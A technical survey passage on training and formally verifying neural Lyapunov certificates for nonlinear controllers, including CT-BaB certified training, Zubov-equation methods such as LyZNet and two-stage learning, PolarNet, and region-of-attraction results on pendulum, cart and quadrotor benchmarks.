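The quadrotor has to hold a constant height above the ground, using six lidar beams that measure distances up to 5 metres. Each reading depends on the height divided by the cosine of an angle, capped at the maximum range. Sum-of-squares programs can't handle this function directly, but α,β-CROWN can bound each operation in it. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor with output feedback.

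The certified set is very small. The box covers heights within 0.1 metres of the target and height estimates off by at most 0.05 metres. Shi and colleagues measured the certified set's volume as 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, about one part in 150,000 of the box. A box with the same proportions and this volume would extend only about 2 centimetres above and below the target height. In simulations, the controller worked from most states in the full box, but the proof covers only the certified set.

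The proof also assumes exact sensor readings and exact equations of motion. It allows uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate.

### Are cheap counterexamples enough?

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD counterexamples are sufficient to guide training, and that the computationally intensive verifier has to run only afterward. Their results support this for systems with up to eight variables and networks with at most 16 neurons per layer. All of these networks passed verification, although they were trained without counterexamples from a solver. This is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' solver-only test.

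But they did not compare their method with a version that feeds the verifier's counterexamples back into training. They also did not report how many training runs failed verification, so their results show that PGD can be enough, but not how often. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, gave success rates over ten random seeds.

Verification can fail because the verifier finds a real counterexample or because it runs out of time. The bisection handles both cases the same way, by lowering ρ. This helps if the difficulty is near the edge of S, but it makes the certified set smaller. If V fails to decrease at states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, every positive level fails and the search never finds a starting point.

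The remaining option is to train further, as Shi and colleagues suggest. A real counterexample could be added to the training set, but a timeout provides no new training data.

For the quadrotor, Yang and colleagues also trained with the old condition, which requires V to decrease over the whole box. PGD always found counterexamples, both with full state information and with lidar, so there was no point in attempting verification. With the new condition, PGD soon found none. Since both versions used PGD to search for counterexamples, the new condition made the difference between failure and success on this system.

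As the first section showed, V can decrease throughout a box even if some trajectories leave it and never return. Their explanation that the old condition works only if the whole box lies within the true ROA is therefore slightly too strong. The old condition does rule out a trajectory that stays in the box forever without converging.

An earlier result also suggests that this kind of system can satisfy the old condition. In 2021, Dai and colleagues verified it for a 2D quadrotor on almost the same box, with a slightly lower limit on the rotation speed. They used a neural V, although their proof covered only an approximation of the dynamics. The failure in 2024 may therefore be partly due to the quadratic V, which can take far fewer shapes to satisfy the condition in the corners of a large box.

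Verification can be slow even when PGD finds no violations. PGD evaluates the networks at individual states, whereas the verifier depends on how tightly straight lines can bound them over whole boxes, so one controller may need many more splits than another even if both satisfy the condition everywhere. In this method, only the penalty on the weights encourages tight bounds. Shi and colleagues blame this mismatch between training and verification for the 8.9 hours that the lidar quadrotor took, and they train on the verifier's bounds instead.

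## Training on certified bounds instead of single points, 2024 to 2026

Training on the lidar quadrotor took seven and a half minutes, but verification took 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues measured this with Yang and colleagues' released code. PGD can stop finding counterexamples long before the bounds are tight enough for a quick proof.

Shi and colleagues' method, Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound (CT-BaB), trains the networks on certified bounds. A preprint, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), covered three systems. The version published in June 2026 covers more systems, including the lidar quadrotor, and verifies them faster. The results below come from the published version unless attributed to the preprint.

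### No counterexample, but no proof either

A system with two states shows how this happens. Let

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + k|y_t|, y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t,

with V = |x| + |y|, where k is a controller weight that training can change. Consider the box where x lies between 1 and 4 and y between −1 and 1. In one step, V changes by

−0.5x + (k − 0.5)|y|.

If k = 0.5, the second term vanishes and V falls by at least 0.5 everywhere in the box, so PGD finds no counterexample.

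Linear bound propagation gives a much looser bound. On this range of y, the best straight line above |y| is the constant 1, and the best one below it is the constant 0. The verifier has to use the upper line for k|y| in the next x and 0.5|y| in the next value of V, and the lower line for −|y| in the current value of V. Its bound on the change in V is therefore −0.5 + k + 0.5 = k. With k = 0.5, the bound allows V to rise by 0.5, although V actually falls by at least 0.5.

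A verifier can resolve this by splitting the box, but a network with many such boxes needs a lot of splitting. Training on the bound can also help. The bound's derivative with respect to k is 1, so a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers k to 0.4 and also lowers the bound. Training on single states would leave k unchanged.

The same approach works for whole networks. Bound propagation consists of ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so software can differentiate the final bound with respect to every weight. Li and colleagues see this as a practical advantage over solvers like dReal.

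### The training loop

Researchers had already used certified training to make classifiers robust to small changes in their inputs. In that work, each bound covers only a small neighborhood of one training example. A Lyapunov condition has to hold throughout the region of interest, but a single bound over the whole region is too loose to be useful. CT-BaB therefore trains on a set of non-overlapping boxes that together cover the region.

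1. Divide the region into a grid of boxes, roughly enough for one training batch of 30,000.
2. For each box in a batch, compute an upper bound on the violation over the box. The violation is the one from Yang and colleagues' condition, so a box that lies wholly outside the sublevel set S passes automatically.
3. Run ten steps of PGD inside each box to look for an actual violation.
4. Update V and the controller by gradient descent on the loss below.
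5. After the first 100 updates, start splitting. Cut each box that still has a positive bound in half, and replace it with the two halves.
6. After training, verify the finished networks with α,β-CROWN, which can split the remaining boxes much further.

Let ḡ(b) be the upper bound on the violation over box b, and g(x_b) the violation at the state that PGD finds there. The loss is the average over all boxes of

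max(0, ḡ(b) + ε) + λ · max(0, g(x_b) + ε),

plus a term that keeps S from shrinking. Both the margin ε and the weight λ are 0.0001.

The term for S uses random states from the region in place of the candidate states that Yang and colleagues took from LQR. If the share of these states inside S is below a target, the term lowers V at the sampled states until the share reaches the target. The level ρ stays at 1 throughout training. The target share, the only setting that Shi and colleagues tuned for each system, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and path tracking, and 0.1 for the other systems. The networks start from random weights, whereas the earlier counterexample methods usually started from an LQR controller.

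To save time, CT-BaB computes simple interval bounds for the hidden layers and uses the tighter linear method for the final output.

### One split, worked out

CT-BaB tries cutting a box along each state variable and keeps the cut that gives the lowest total loss. In the example, k is 0.4 after one gradient step, so the box's bound is 0.4 and the box still fails. The table compares the two possible cuts, ignoring the margin and the PGD term.

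| Cut | New boxes | Bounds on the change in V | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through x | x from 1 to 2.5, and from 2.5 to 4 | 0.4 and −0.35 | 0.4 |
| Through y | y from −1 to 0, and from 0 to 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |

Cutting the box at y = 0 is the better choice, even though the box is longer in the x direction. Because |y| is linear on each side of the cut, the bounds are exact and both halves pass. Cutting the longest side would have left one half with the same bound as before.

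### A box compared with a counterexample

A stored counterexample is a state where some version of the networks violated the Lyapunov condition. Training on it repairs that state, and perhaps its neighbors, but does not prove that the condition holds elsewhere. If the certified bound for a box is zero or less, the condition holds at every state in the box. However, a counterexample is a real failure when it is found, whereas a positive bound may only mean that the box is too large.

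Boxes also take more computation, because training has to differentiate through the calculation of each bound. The learner has to keep every box to cover the whole region, whereas it can discard old counterexamples or draw a few at random, as Wu and colleagues' method, DITL, does.

Each proof is also valid only for the weights at which it was computed, so a box that passed may fail after an update and need another split. The quadrotor run ended with 29 million boxes, and a single pass over them would take almost 1,000 of the run's maximum of 15,000 updates. Storage is less of a problem, since 29 million six-dimensional boxes take up about 1.4 gigabytes in single precision.

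If every box passes at the same weights, training has already proved the condition, and no separate verification is needed. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) stop training when this happens, for systems with random noise. Their certificate is a Lyapunov-like function that gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe set. Conversely, they prove that if a function satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss tends to zero as the boxes become smaller.

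That converse does not hold for a Lyapunov function near the equilibrium, where the decrease condition holds only with equality. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem because their function doesn't have to decrease inside the goal set. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) describes a similar training method, based on interval bounds over a partition, for proving that neighboring trajectories converge towards each other.

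CT-BaB training can end before every box passes. In the published experiments, up to 6 percent of boxes still failed at that point, and α,β-CROWN had to finish the proof. The verifier can start from the training boxes instead of the whole region, so it doesn't repeat the splits.

### Counterexamples are still part of the loss

PGD still searches every box in a batch, but CT-BaB doesn't store the states it finds. The violation at any of these states can't exceed the bound for its box, so PGD can't reveal a failure that the bound misses. PGD can still provide a more useful gradient than the bound does, because its gradient comes from a state that actually fails. Shi and colleagues say that using PGD removes most counterexamples sooner and helps in boxes whose bounds are still too loose.

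Neither the preprint nor the published version reports a test without the PGD term, so it is unclear how much the term matters. In the published formula, it has one ten-thousandth of the weight of the bound for the same box. The preprint's formula applies the same λ to the largest PGD violation instead of the average. If that means the largest in a batch of 30,000, that violation has about three times the weight of the bound for its box.

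### Results

The table compares CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' counterexample training, except for the cart, where the earlier result comes from DITL. The certified ROA is an area or volume, estimated by counting grid points.

| System | Variables | Earlier ROA | CT-BaB ROA | Earlier verification | CT-BaB, from the whole region | CT-BaB, from training boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
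| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 seconds | 12 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 187 | 458 | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 seconds | 19 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 94 seconds | 49 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 2.2 minutes | 68 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
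| Planar drone (PVTOL) | 6 | none | 47.0 | none | 109 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 hours | 144 seconds | 49 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours |

The PVTOL result fills the gap left by the coding error in DITL. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, V is a neural network only for path tracking and for the pendulum with full state information. It is quadratic for every other system in the table.

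In high dimensions, volume ratios make the gains look larger than they are. A set with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. For the lidar quadrotor, a box with the certified volume and the same proportions as the region of interest would extend about 4 centimetres above and below the target height, compared with about 2 before.

For the quadrotor with full state information, verification was 27 times faster even without the training boxes, and the certified set was larger. This is good evidence that training on bounds makes networks easier to verify. The lidar result is less clear, because verification timed out after 12 hours when it started from the whole region. It succeeded when it started from the training boxes, though the final check still went through 2.7 billion boxes.

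Training takes longer, which offsets at least some of the time saved in verification. For the quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. But for the lidar quadrotor, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

In the preprint, verification for the quadrotor took 11.5 minutes, with the same certified volume. Li and colleagues write in their May 2026 tutorial that certified training makes verification five times faster on this system, which matches the preprint rather than the published result.

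These results come from successful runs. Haoyu Li and Huan Zhang, who both worked on CT-BaB, later compared it with their newer method in *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The table gives the success rates they found for the two older methods.

| System | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path tracking | 80% | 80% |
| Van der Pol oscillator (two states) | 100% | 100% |
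| Pole on a cart | 0% | 20% |
| 2D quadrotor | 100% | 80% |

Training on bounds therefore did not make success much more likely in this comparison.

### Why the choice of cut matters

Only the preprint includes an ablation, a test that removes or replaces parts of the method. The ablation compares three ways of dividing the region for the 2D quadrotor.

| Division into boxes | Boxes at the end | All boxes that pass | Boxes that pass, leaving out those proved to be outside S | Volume of S | Fully verified |
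| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut with the lowest loss | 34 million | 88% | 87% | 54.4 | yes |
| Fine grid, no further cuts | 65 million | 99.95% | 38% | 0.08 | no |
| Cut through the longest side | 20 million | 90% | 56% | 0.0095 | no |

The fixed grid failed despite having the highest overall pass rate, because training made S so small that nearly every box was outside it and passed automatically. When Shi and colleagues gave more weight to the term that enlarges S, training with the two simpler rules did not converge, and PGD found many counterexamples.

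This shows that the rule for cutting boxes is essential on this system, but it doesn't show how much of the larger ROA comes from the bounds. CT-BaB also differs from Yang and colleagues' method in its starting weights and how it enlarges S. Separating these effects would require a run that keeps both changes but trains only on PGD counterexamples.

### Early training and higher dimensions

Bounds are loosest at the start of training, when the boxes are large and the weights are random. Many of the early gradient steps may therefore tighten the bounds rather than reduce actual violations. Starting with smaller boxes would help, but in the ablation even 65 million fixed boxes were not enough.

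The number of boxes grows quickly with dimension. Halving every side of a box gives 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 256 in eight. CT-BaB avoids much of this growth by cutting only one side at a time, and only in boxes that fail. Even so, it ended with about 69,000 boxes for the large-torque pendulum, 3.8 million for the cart and 29 million for the quadrotor.

According to the preprint, the boxes concentrate where at least one state variable is close to its equilibrium value. For the two-state systems, these boxes are often close to the equilibrium itself, where V is small and the condition has little slack. For the six-state quadrotor, the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because 47 percent of random states have at least one variable within a tenth of its range from zero.

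Kong and colleagues limit the growth by splitting only the boxes with the largest violations and periodically merging neighboring boxes. Their method still reaches its practical limit at about five dimensions. That number isn't directly comparable with CT-BaB's eight, because random noise adds second derivatives to the condition. For systems with up to ten dimensions, they switch to random samples, which guarantee only that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a small part of the region. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the networks' internal activations as well as on the state.

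### What happens to the controller

Training on bounds can also make a controller more cautious than necessary. In the two-state example, V falls throughout the box for any k below 1, but the uncut box passes only when k reaches 0. If the k|y| term did something useful, such as saving energy, training would remove it to make the proof easier. Cutting the box avoids this, so the effect should be strongest where boxes are still large.

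Neither version of the CT-BaB paper reports energy use, tracking error or settling time, so the size of any loss in control performance is unknown. A larger region of attraction doesn't rule out a loss, because a controller can bring the system back from more states but more slowly.

The guaranteed convergence is slow. The preprint requires V to shrink by a fraction κ = 0.001 per step for the pendulum and path tracking. With steps of 0.05 seconds, this guarantees only that V halves every 35 seconds, although the controllers may converge much faster.

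For the quadrotor, the preprint sets κ to zero, citing Yang and colleagues for this choice. The condition then allows V to stay constant, so it proves that the state never leaves S, but not that the state converges to the equilibrium. V probably falls at almost every state, but a proof of convergence needs a positive κ or a separate argument. The published version defines κ as positive but doesn't list the values used in its experiments.

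## The return of expansion: growing the region first, then removing counterexamples, 2024 to 2026

Yang et al. and Shi et al. both trained within a region of interest that the user had to choose, and added a loss term to keep the sublevel set from shrinking. From 2024, other researchers returned to the idea behind the 2018 Lyapunov neural network and made growing the region a separate step. Several also replaced the usual inequality for V with an equation whose solution gives the boundary of the true ROA.

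### Enlarging a cube inside the level set

*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) builds on Dai and colleagues' min-max method, in which a mixed-integer program (MIP) finds the worst violation and supplies its gradient. V is a sum of piecewise linear functions, each of which depends only on the state's position along one fixed direction. Together they make V increase along every ray from the equilibrium, so V is positive by construction. Each sublevel set contains the straight line from the equilibrium to any of its states, and is therefore connected.

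The level r stays fixed, and training reshapes V so that the set V ≤ r grows. To measure the set, the solver finds the smallest number l such that V(x) ≤ l · max|x_i| at every state x in the set. V equals r on the set's edge, so max|x_i| is at least r/l there, and a cube of half-width r/l fits inside. Lowering l enlarges this cube.

For example, let V = |x| + 2|y| and r = 3. The set is a diamond that reaches x = ±3 and y = ±1.5. The ratio of V to the larger of |x| and |y| is highest where |x| = |y|, which gives l = 3 and a square of half-width r/l = 1. If training lowers the weight on |y| from 2 to 1, l falls to 2 and the half-width rises to 1.5. The diamond's area doubles from 9 to 18.

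A step chosen only to lower l could break the decrease condition, so Wang and colleagues use a small linear program to choose a direction that lowers l without increasing the worst violation, at least for small steps. They then retrain on the enlarged set until the solver finds no violation, and expand it again.

The proof for each accepted set is exact, but it applies to a ReLU network that approximates the dynamics, and Wang and colleagues do not bound the approximation error. When the set outgrows the region of interest, they lower the level until it fits. For the pendulum, they lowered it from 3.0 to 2.3.

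The shape of V also made training faster. On four systems with two to four states, training on a fixed box took 24 to 89 percent less time than with a generic ReLU network of similar size. Expansion took between 32 minutes and just over four hours. Wang and colleagues show larger regions in their plots but don't report their areas.

### An equation that marks the true boundary

Many functions satisfy the inequality V' < 0, and most of them reveal little about where the true ROA ends. In the 1950s, Vladimir Zubov published a theorem that uses an equation instead. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, study it in this form:

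∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)).

Here Ψ is positive except at the equilibrium. W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in an open region, and tends to 1 at the region's edge. If such a W exists, and neither W nor Ψ approaches zero away from the equilibrium, the region is exactly the ROA.

The construction of W starts with a function ω(x) that is positive except at the equilibrium. Adding up ω along the whole trajectory from x gives V(x), which is infinite if the trajectory does not converge to the equilibrium. If the trajectory converges, V(x) is finite, provided the equilibrium is exponentially stable and ω is smooth enough. Setting W = 1 − e^(−V) maps these values to between 0 and 1, with W = 1 everywhere outside the ROA.

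Without exponential stability, the choice of cost ω can determine whether the total cost along a trajectory is finite. For x' = −x³, every trajectory converges to 0, but so slowly that the total of ω = x² is infinite from every starting state except 0. With ω = |x|^(5/2), the total is finite.

For the scalar system x' = −x + x³, the cost ω = 2x² gives V = −ln(1 − x²), and therefore W = x². A direct check confirms the equation:

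W' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2x²(1 − W).

No V can satisfy the decrease condition on the whole box [−1.1, 1.1], but Zubov's equation still has a solution there, because setting W = 1 beyond ±1 makes both sides of the equation zero. The box can therefore be larger than the ROA. The true ROA ends at x = ±1, where W reaches 1.

A network can learn W by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. The constant W = 1 also solves the equation, so training must also enforce W(0) = 0 and usually includes values of W computed from simulated trajectories.

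### LyZNet: Zubov's equation with a dReal proof

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) is a software tool that trains W in this way for systems without a free input. It then uses dReal to find the highest level it can prove. It doesn't train on counterexamples.

dReal cannot verify decrease right up to the equilibrium, so LyZNet covers the states nearby with a quadratic function xᵀPx from the linearized system. Let g(x) = f(x) − Ax be the nonlinear remainder, and Dg its matrix of derivatives. LyZNet asks dReal to prove

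2|P·Dg(x)| ≤ r,

where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q in PA + AᵀP = −Q. At the equilibrium the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so dReal's tolerance no longer causes a problem. In the scalar example, P = 1/2, Q = 1 and Dg = 3x², so the condition is 3x² ≤ r. This proves convergence for |x| up to about 0.577. W then only has to show that states farther out reach this set. Hu and colleagues' later local argument is similar, but they estimated the derivatives from samples, whereas dReal bounds them over the whole set.

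For the widely used pendulum benchmark with a linear controller, this local check alone proved global stability within a millisecond. This supports the earlier point that we can learn little about the controller from the size of the certified region on such a pendulum.

The table gives the share of the true ROA covered by LyZNet's certified sets and by those from degree-six sum-of-squares (SOS) functions. LyZNet's networks have two hidden layers of 30 neurons.

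| System (two states each) | Highest proved level of W | LyZNet | SOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 0.871 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Same oscillator, μ = 3 | 0.642 | 85.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 0.740 | 82.3% | 18.5% |

In theory the level could approach 1, but approximation errors keep it lower. The gap in the last row is large partly because the power system's equations contain sines, which SOS had to replace with a Taylor polynomial. Training took about 500 seconds on a 2020 laptop, and verification took 200 to 2,000 seconds.

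LyZNet also certified a ten-state system, but with quadratic Lyapunov functions rather than neural ones. On the largest box, checking all ten variables together gave no result in 12 hours, while splitting the system into five pairs of variables reduced the check to about two seconds. Neural functions certified smaller regions than the quadratic ones on this system.

### Growing an estimate, then repairing it

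In *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong, Bin Hu and Huan Zhang train a controller together with W, in continuous time. The true ROA therefore changes during training. The first stage grows an estimate of it by repeating these steps:

1. Use projected gradient descent (PGD) to collect one batch of states where W ≤ c, with c close to 1, and another where W is as close to 1 as possible.
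2. Train W on Zubov's equation at these states, and train the controller to make W fall faster.
3. At regular intervals, simulate trajectories from states where W ≤ c. Stretch the training box to contain every state that the convergent trajectories pass through, then enlarge it by a constant factor.

Step 1 matters more as the dimension grows. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final ROA fills less than 1 percent of the training box, so almost all random samples would lie outside it. Training only on states outside the ROA can shrink the estimate towards the equilibrium, and training only on states inside it provides no signal to enlarge the estimate.

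For step 2, simulating every trajectory until it converges would take too long. They simulate about 50 steps of 0.001 seconds and use the network's own value of W for the rest. In the scalar example, a trajectory that starts at 0.9 accumulates a cost of 0.080 in 0.05 units of time and reaches 0.891. If the network correctly gives W = 0.794 there, the training target at 0.9 is 1 − e^(−0.080)(1 − 0.794) = 0.81, which is also correct. If the network's value is wrong, the target is wrong too, so correct values have to spread outward from the equilibrium during training. (Their version uses tanh instead of 1 − e^(−V).)

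The trajectory in the first section that climbed from x = 1, y = 8 to about x = 137 shows why step 3 follows whole trajectories. A fixed box of half-width 10 would cut it off. Before the final enlargement, step 3 stretches the box to about 137 in the x direction but only to 8 in the y direction.

The controller's formula guarantees the correct input at the equilibrium. According to the paper, Chang and colleagues' released code wrongly forces zero steering at the equilibrium for the vehicle on a circular path, although following a circle requires some steering.

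The second stage uses PGD to find counterexamples, which are states inside the estimate where W fails to decrease, and trains W to remove them. A penalty keeps W close to its earlier values at the equilibrium and at the edge of the box, so that this training doesn't undo the shape from the first stage. The search leaves out a small set around the equilibrium because W(0) is not exactly zero.

### Verifying the derivative

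In discrete time, α,β-CROWN only has to bound V at two successive states, but in continuous time it has to bound ∇W·f, which contains products of the network's derivatives and the dynamics. The derivative of tanh is the bell-shaped function 1 − tanh². Combining existing bounds for tanh and squares gives loose bounds on this function, so Haoyu Li and his coauthors derived straight lines that bound it directly from above and below.

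They check that W falls wherever c₁ < W ≤ c₂, and that the motion points inward on any part of the box's boundary where W ≤ c₂. If both hold, trajectories that start in the set W ≤ c₂ enter the smaller set W ≤ c₁ and stay there. This proves practical stability but not convergence to the equilibrium, which LyZNet proves with an additional local check.

Yang and colleagues needed a separate verification run for every level in their bisection. Here the verifier adjusts both levels during a single run. Suppose it is checking the band from 0.05 to 0.95 and finds a counterexample where W = 0.93. It lowers c₂ to just below 0.93 and continues. The boxes it has already proved remain valid, because the condition now has to hold on a smaller set. If the counterexample were at W = 0.06, the verifier would raise c₁ instead. A counterexample at W = 0.5 would force it to discard half the band, so this works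 well only if training has already removed the counterexamples from the middle of the band.

### Large regions, but fewer proofs

The table gives volumes averaged over five seeds. For the earlier results, the researchers ran both Yang and colleagues' method and Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound (CT-BaB) themselves and reported whichever did better.

| System | States | Best earlier ROA | Two-stage ROA | Strongest check passed |
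| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 24 | 122 | formal proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | formal proof |
| Planar drone (PVTOL) | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | PGD search |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | PGD search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | PGD search |
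| 3D quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories |

The cart is the best evidence for the method. Its certified set has about 330 times the volume of the earlier one, or about four times the width in each direction, and the proof took 21 hours. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier methods work in discrete time and within fixed boxes.

The largest gains are on systems without a full proof. The 2D quadrotor's estimated set has about 150,000 times the volume of the earlier sets, or about seven times the width, but unlike them it has not been proved. It rests on a search that found no counterexamples. For this system, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove that trajectories cannot leave the smaller set W ≤ 0.2, which does not show that they converge. On the 3D quadrotor, longer PGD searches often found counterexamples after training, although all of the more than one million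 simulated trajectories converged.

On the two-state systems, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds and dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours, which makes α,β-CROWN 30 to 10,000 times faster. dReal returned no result on the cart.

In experiments on the cart and the 2D quadrotor, every run that used only the first stage passed the trajectory test but failed the PGD test. With only the second stage, or with random sampling in the first stage, every run failed even the trajectory test. So the first stage produces a working controller, and the second repairs the certificate. All the versions kept the expanding box, so these experiments don't show how much the box matters. They also don't separate the effect of Zubov's equation from that of the sampling.

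### Adding rings without retraining

Ledesma Martin and Pauli's method, which follows Wu and colleagues' DITL, expands the region after training. Once the mixed-integer verifier has proved that V decreases on the original box, it checks a ring just outside. If the ring passes, the method adds it to the box and checks the next one, stopping at the first failure. The minimum of V just outside the enlarged box then gives a higher level.

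On the pendulum, the half-width of the checked box grew from 12 to an average of 28, close to the experiment's limit of 30. With Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best structured network, the average certified area rose from 132 to 821, and the expansion took a little over two minutes. With a quadratic V, the area rose from 60 to 324. On path tracking, the area rose from 12 to 56 with the quadratic V and from 14 to 24 with the structured network. They suggest that the quadratic V generalizes better outside the training region on this system.

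The structured network, called PLNet, has the form V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². The network G changes the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν, so V lies between μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2. These bounds guarantee a minimum size for the certified set. If a box of half-width d passes, V is at least μ²d²/2 everywhere outside it, so the set contains a ball of radius almost μd/ν. With d = 12, this radius is 6 if ν is twice μ, but less than 0.4 if ν is 32 times μ.

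The experiments show the same trend. In single runs on the pendulum, the expanded area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32. A low ratio makes the sublevel sets rounder, but too low a ratio can leave V too rigid to satisfy the decrease condition.

Each ring must pass in full, so a failure in one corner ends the expansion even if the final sublevel set would not have included that corner. Yang and colleagues' condition would avoid this because it ignores states outside the sublevel set. The proof also excludes a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, so it establishes practical stability.

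### Why extra flat points stop the growth

In continuous time, V' = ∇V·f, so V' is zero at every critical point of V (a state where its gradient is zero), whatever the controller does. A valid V can therefore have only one critical point, at the equilibrium. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx). For positive x, V rises until x ≈ 0.56, falls until x ≈ 0.90 and then rises again. In the system x' = −x + x³, a state between these points moves inward, so V increases. This V therefore can't certify any state beyond 0.56, although the true ROA extends to 1.

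Training the controller at the same time can make this worse. The loss falls when the controller moves the state towards lower values of V, so the state may come to rest in the dip at 0.90. There V' = 0, so the usual penalty max(0, V') is also zero and training can stall. Safety margins and counterexamples make this less likely but don't rule it out.

PolarNet prevents it by construction. It defines V(x) = |Ψ(x)|², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and scales and shifts the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged ones, which makes the layer easy to invert. Because Ψ is smoothly invertible, V can have zero gradient only where Ψ(x) = 0, which is at the equilibrium.

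This still allows curved sublevel sets. For example, Ψ(x, y) = (x, y − x²) gives V = x² + (y − x²)², whose larger sublevel sets bend along the parabola y = x². Wang and colleagues' V cannot have this shape because it has to increase along every ray from the origin. In this example, V falls from 20 at (2, 8) to 16 at (4, 16), which is farther along the same ray.

Zhong and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a system with Lipschitz dynamics has a Lyapunov function with a single critical point. PolarNet can approximate any such function whose second-derivative matrix at the equilibrium is invertible, but it does not guarantee that V decreases, so the result still needs verification. Their main control experiment used a two-state system designed to expose the problem of V having several minima. An existing network for V learned several minima, and the controller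 failed. Training with PolarNet instead produced a controller that stabilized the system in simulation. The argument does not apply in discrete time, where a step can jump across a bump in V.

### Changing parameters and existing controllers

*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the two stages. It deals with systems whose dynamics depend on a measured parameter θ that changes over time, such as the mass of a rocket as it burns fuel. Both V and the controller take θ as an input. V therefore changes with θ as well as with the state, so the decrease condition has to hold for every permitted rate of change of θ. V' is linear in that rate, so checking the extreme rates is enough.

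Their first stage trains on PGD counterexamples over the whole region until fewer than 1 percent of the searched states violate the condition. The second stage is limited to states where V ≤ ρ for every possible θ, and it enlarges this set by lowering V at random states. They tested the method on a pendulum whose motor works at 20 to 100 percent of its strength, and on a six-state quadrotor model with three disturbance forces.

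In both cases, all one million simulated trajectories from the estimated set converged, but about 1 percent of one million PGD samples still violated the decrease condition by more than the tolerance. The condition is stricter than V' < 0, so V may still decrease at those states. The set has no certificate, and Niloy and colleagues explain that existing verifiers don't directly support a constraint that involves a maximum over θ.

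Even a perfect check of this set would leave a gap. Suppose V is x² + 4y² for one value of θ and 4x² + y² for another, with ρ = 4. At (0.8, 0.8), V is 3.2 for both. Under the first θ, the state could move to (1.5, 0), where V falls to 2.25. But V is 9 there under the second θ, so the state has left the checked set. Checking every pair (x, θ) with V(x, θ) ≤ ρ would close this gap. It would also remove the need for the maximum over θ, because these pairs form an ordinary sublevel set.

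Tariq and colleagues study rigid bodies whose controllers have already been trained by reinforcement learning. Each body's orientation or pose belongs to a matrix Lie group, a curved space of rotations or rigid motions. V is the undiscounted sum of squared distances to the goal over all future steps. Like the value function in Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 work, it satisfies a one-step equation, in which V at the current state equals the current squared distance plus V at the next state. This equation describes the whole ROA at once, as Zubov's equation does, so the method needs no growth stage. After training, they set the level just below the lowest value of V among the failing states they find.

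On 31 of 39 controllers, the estimate filled the whole ball of states under study, but so did the estimates from two simple quadratic functions. Tariq and colleagues also tested 55 closed loops with actuator errors, such as thrusters misaligned by 40 degrees, which they selected from 300 because the quadratic functions fell short there. The learned region was larger than both quadratic ones on all 55, typically by about 24 percentage points of the starting states. On 49 of them, it was also larger than the region from a neural V trained only on the decrease condition.

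Simulating V directly took 18 to 48 minutes per loop, compared with 2.5 to 6.7 hours for training, and in most cases gave a region of almost the same size. But the conditions on the learned V involve only a single step, so a verifier can check them without following long trajectories. Tariq and colleagues used interval arithmetic to check them for 11 loops, all rotations in a plane. For the other groups they rely on sampling and search. Their general theorem would guarantee the region if V were accurate to within 0.005, but they do not know whether any trained network is that accurate.

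### What each method proves, compared with 2018

Richards and colleagues certified a set in every round and used it to label the states for the next round. The newer methods differ in whether they certify each enlarged set before expanding it further.

| Method | How the region grows | What is proved about the enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richards and colleagues, 2018 | simulations that end in the certified set | decrease outside a small neighborhood, checked on a grid every round |
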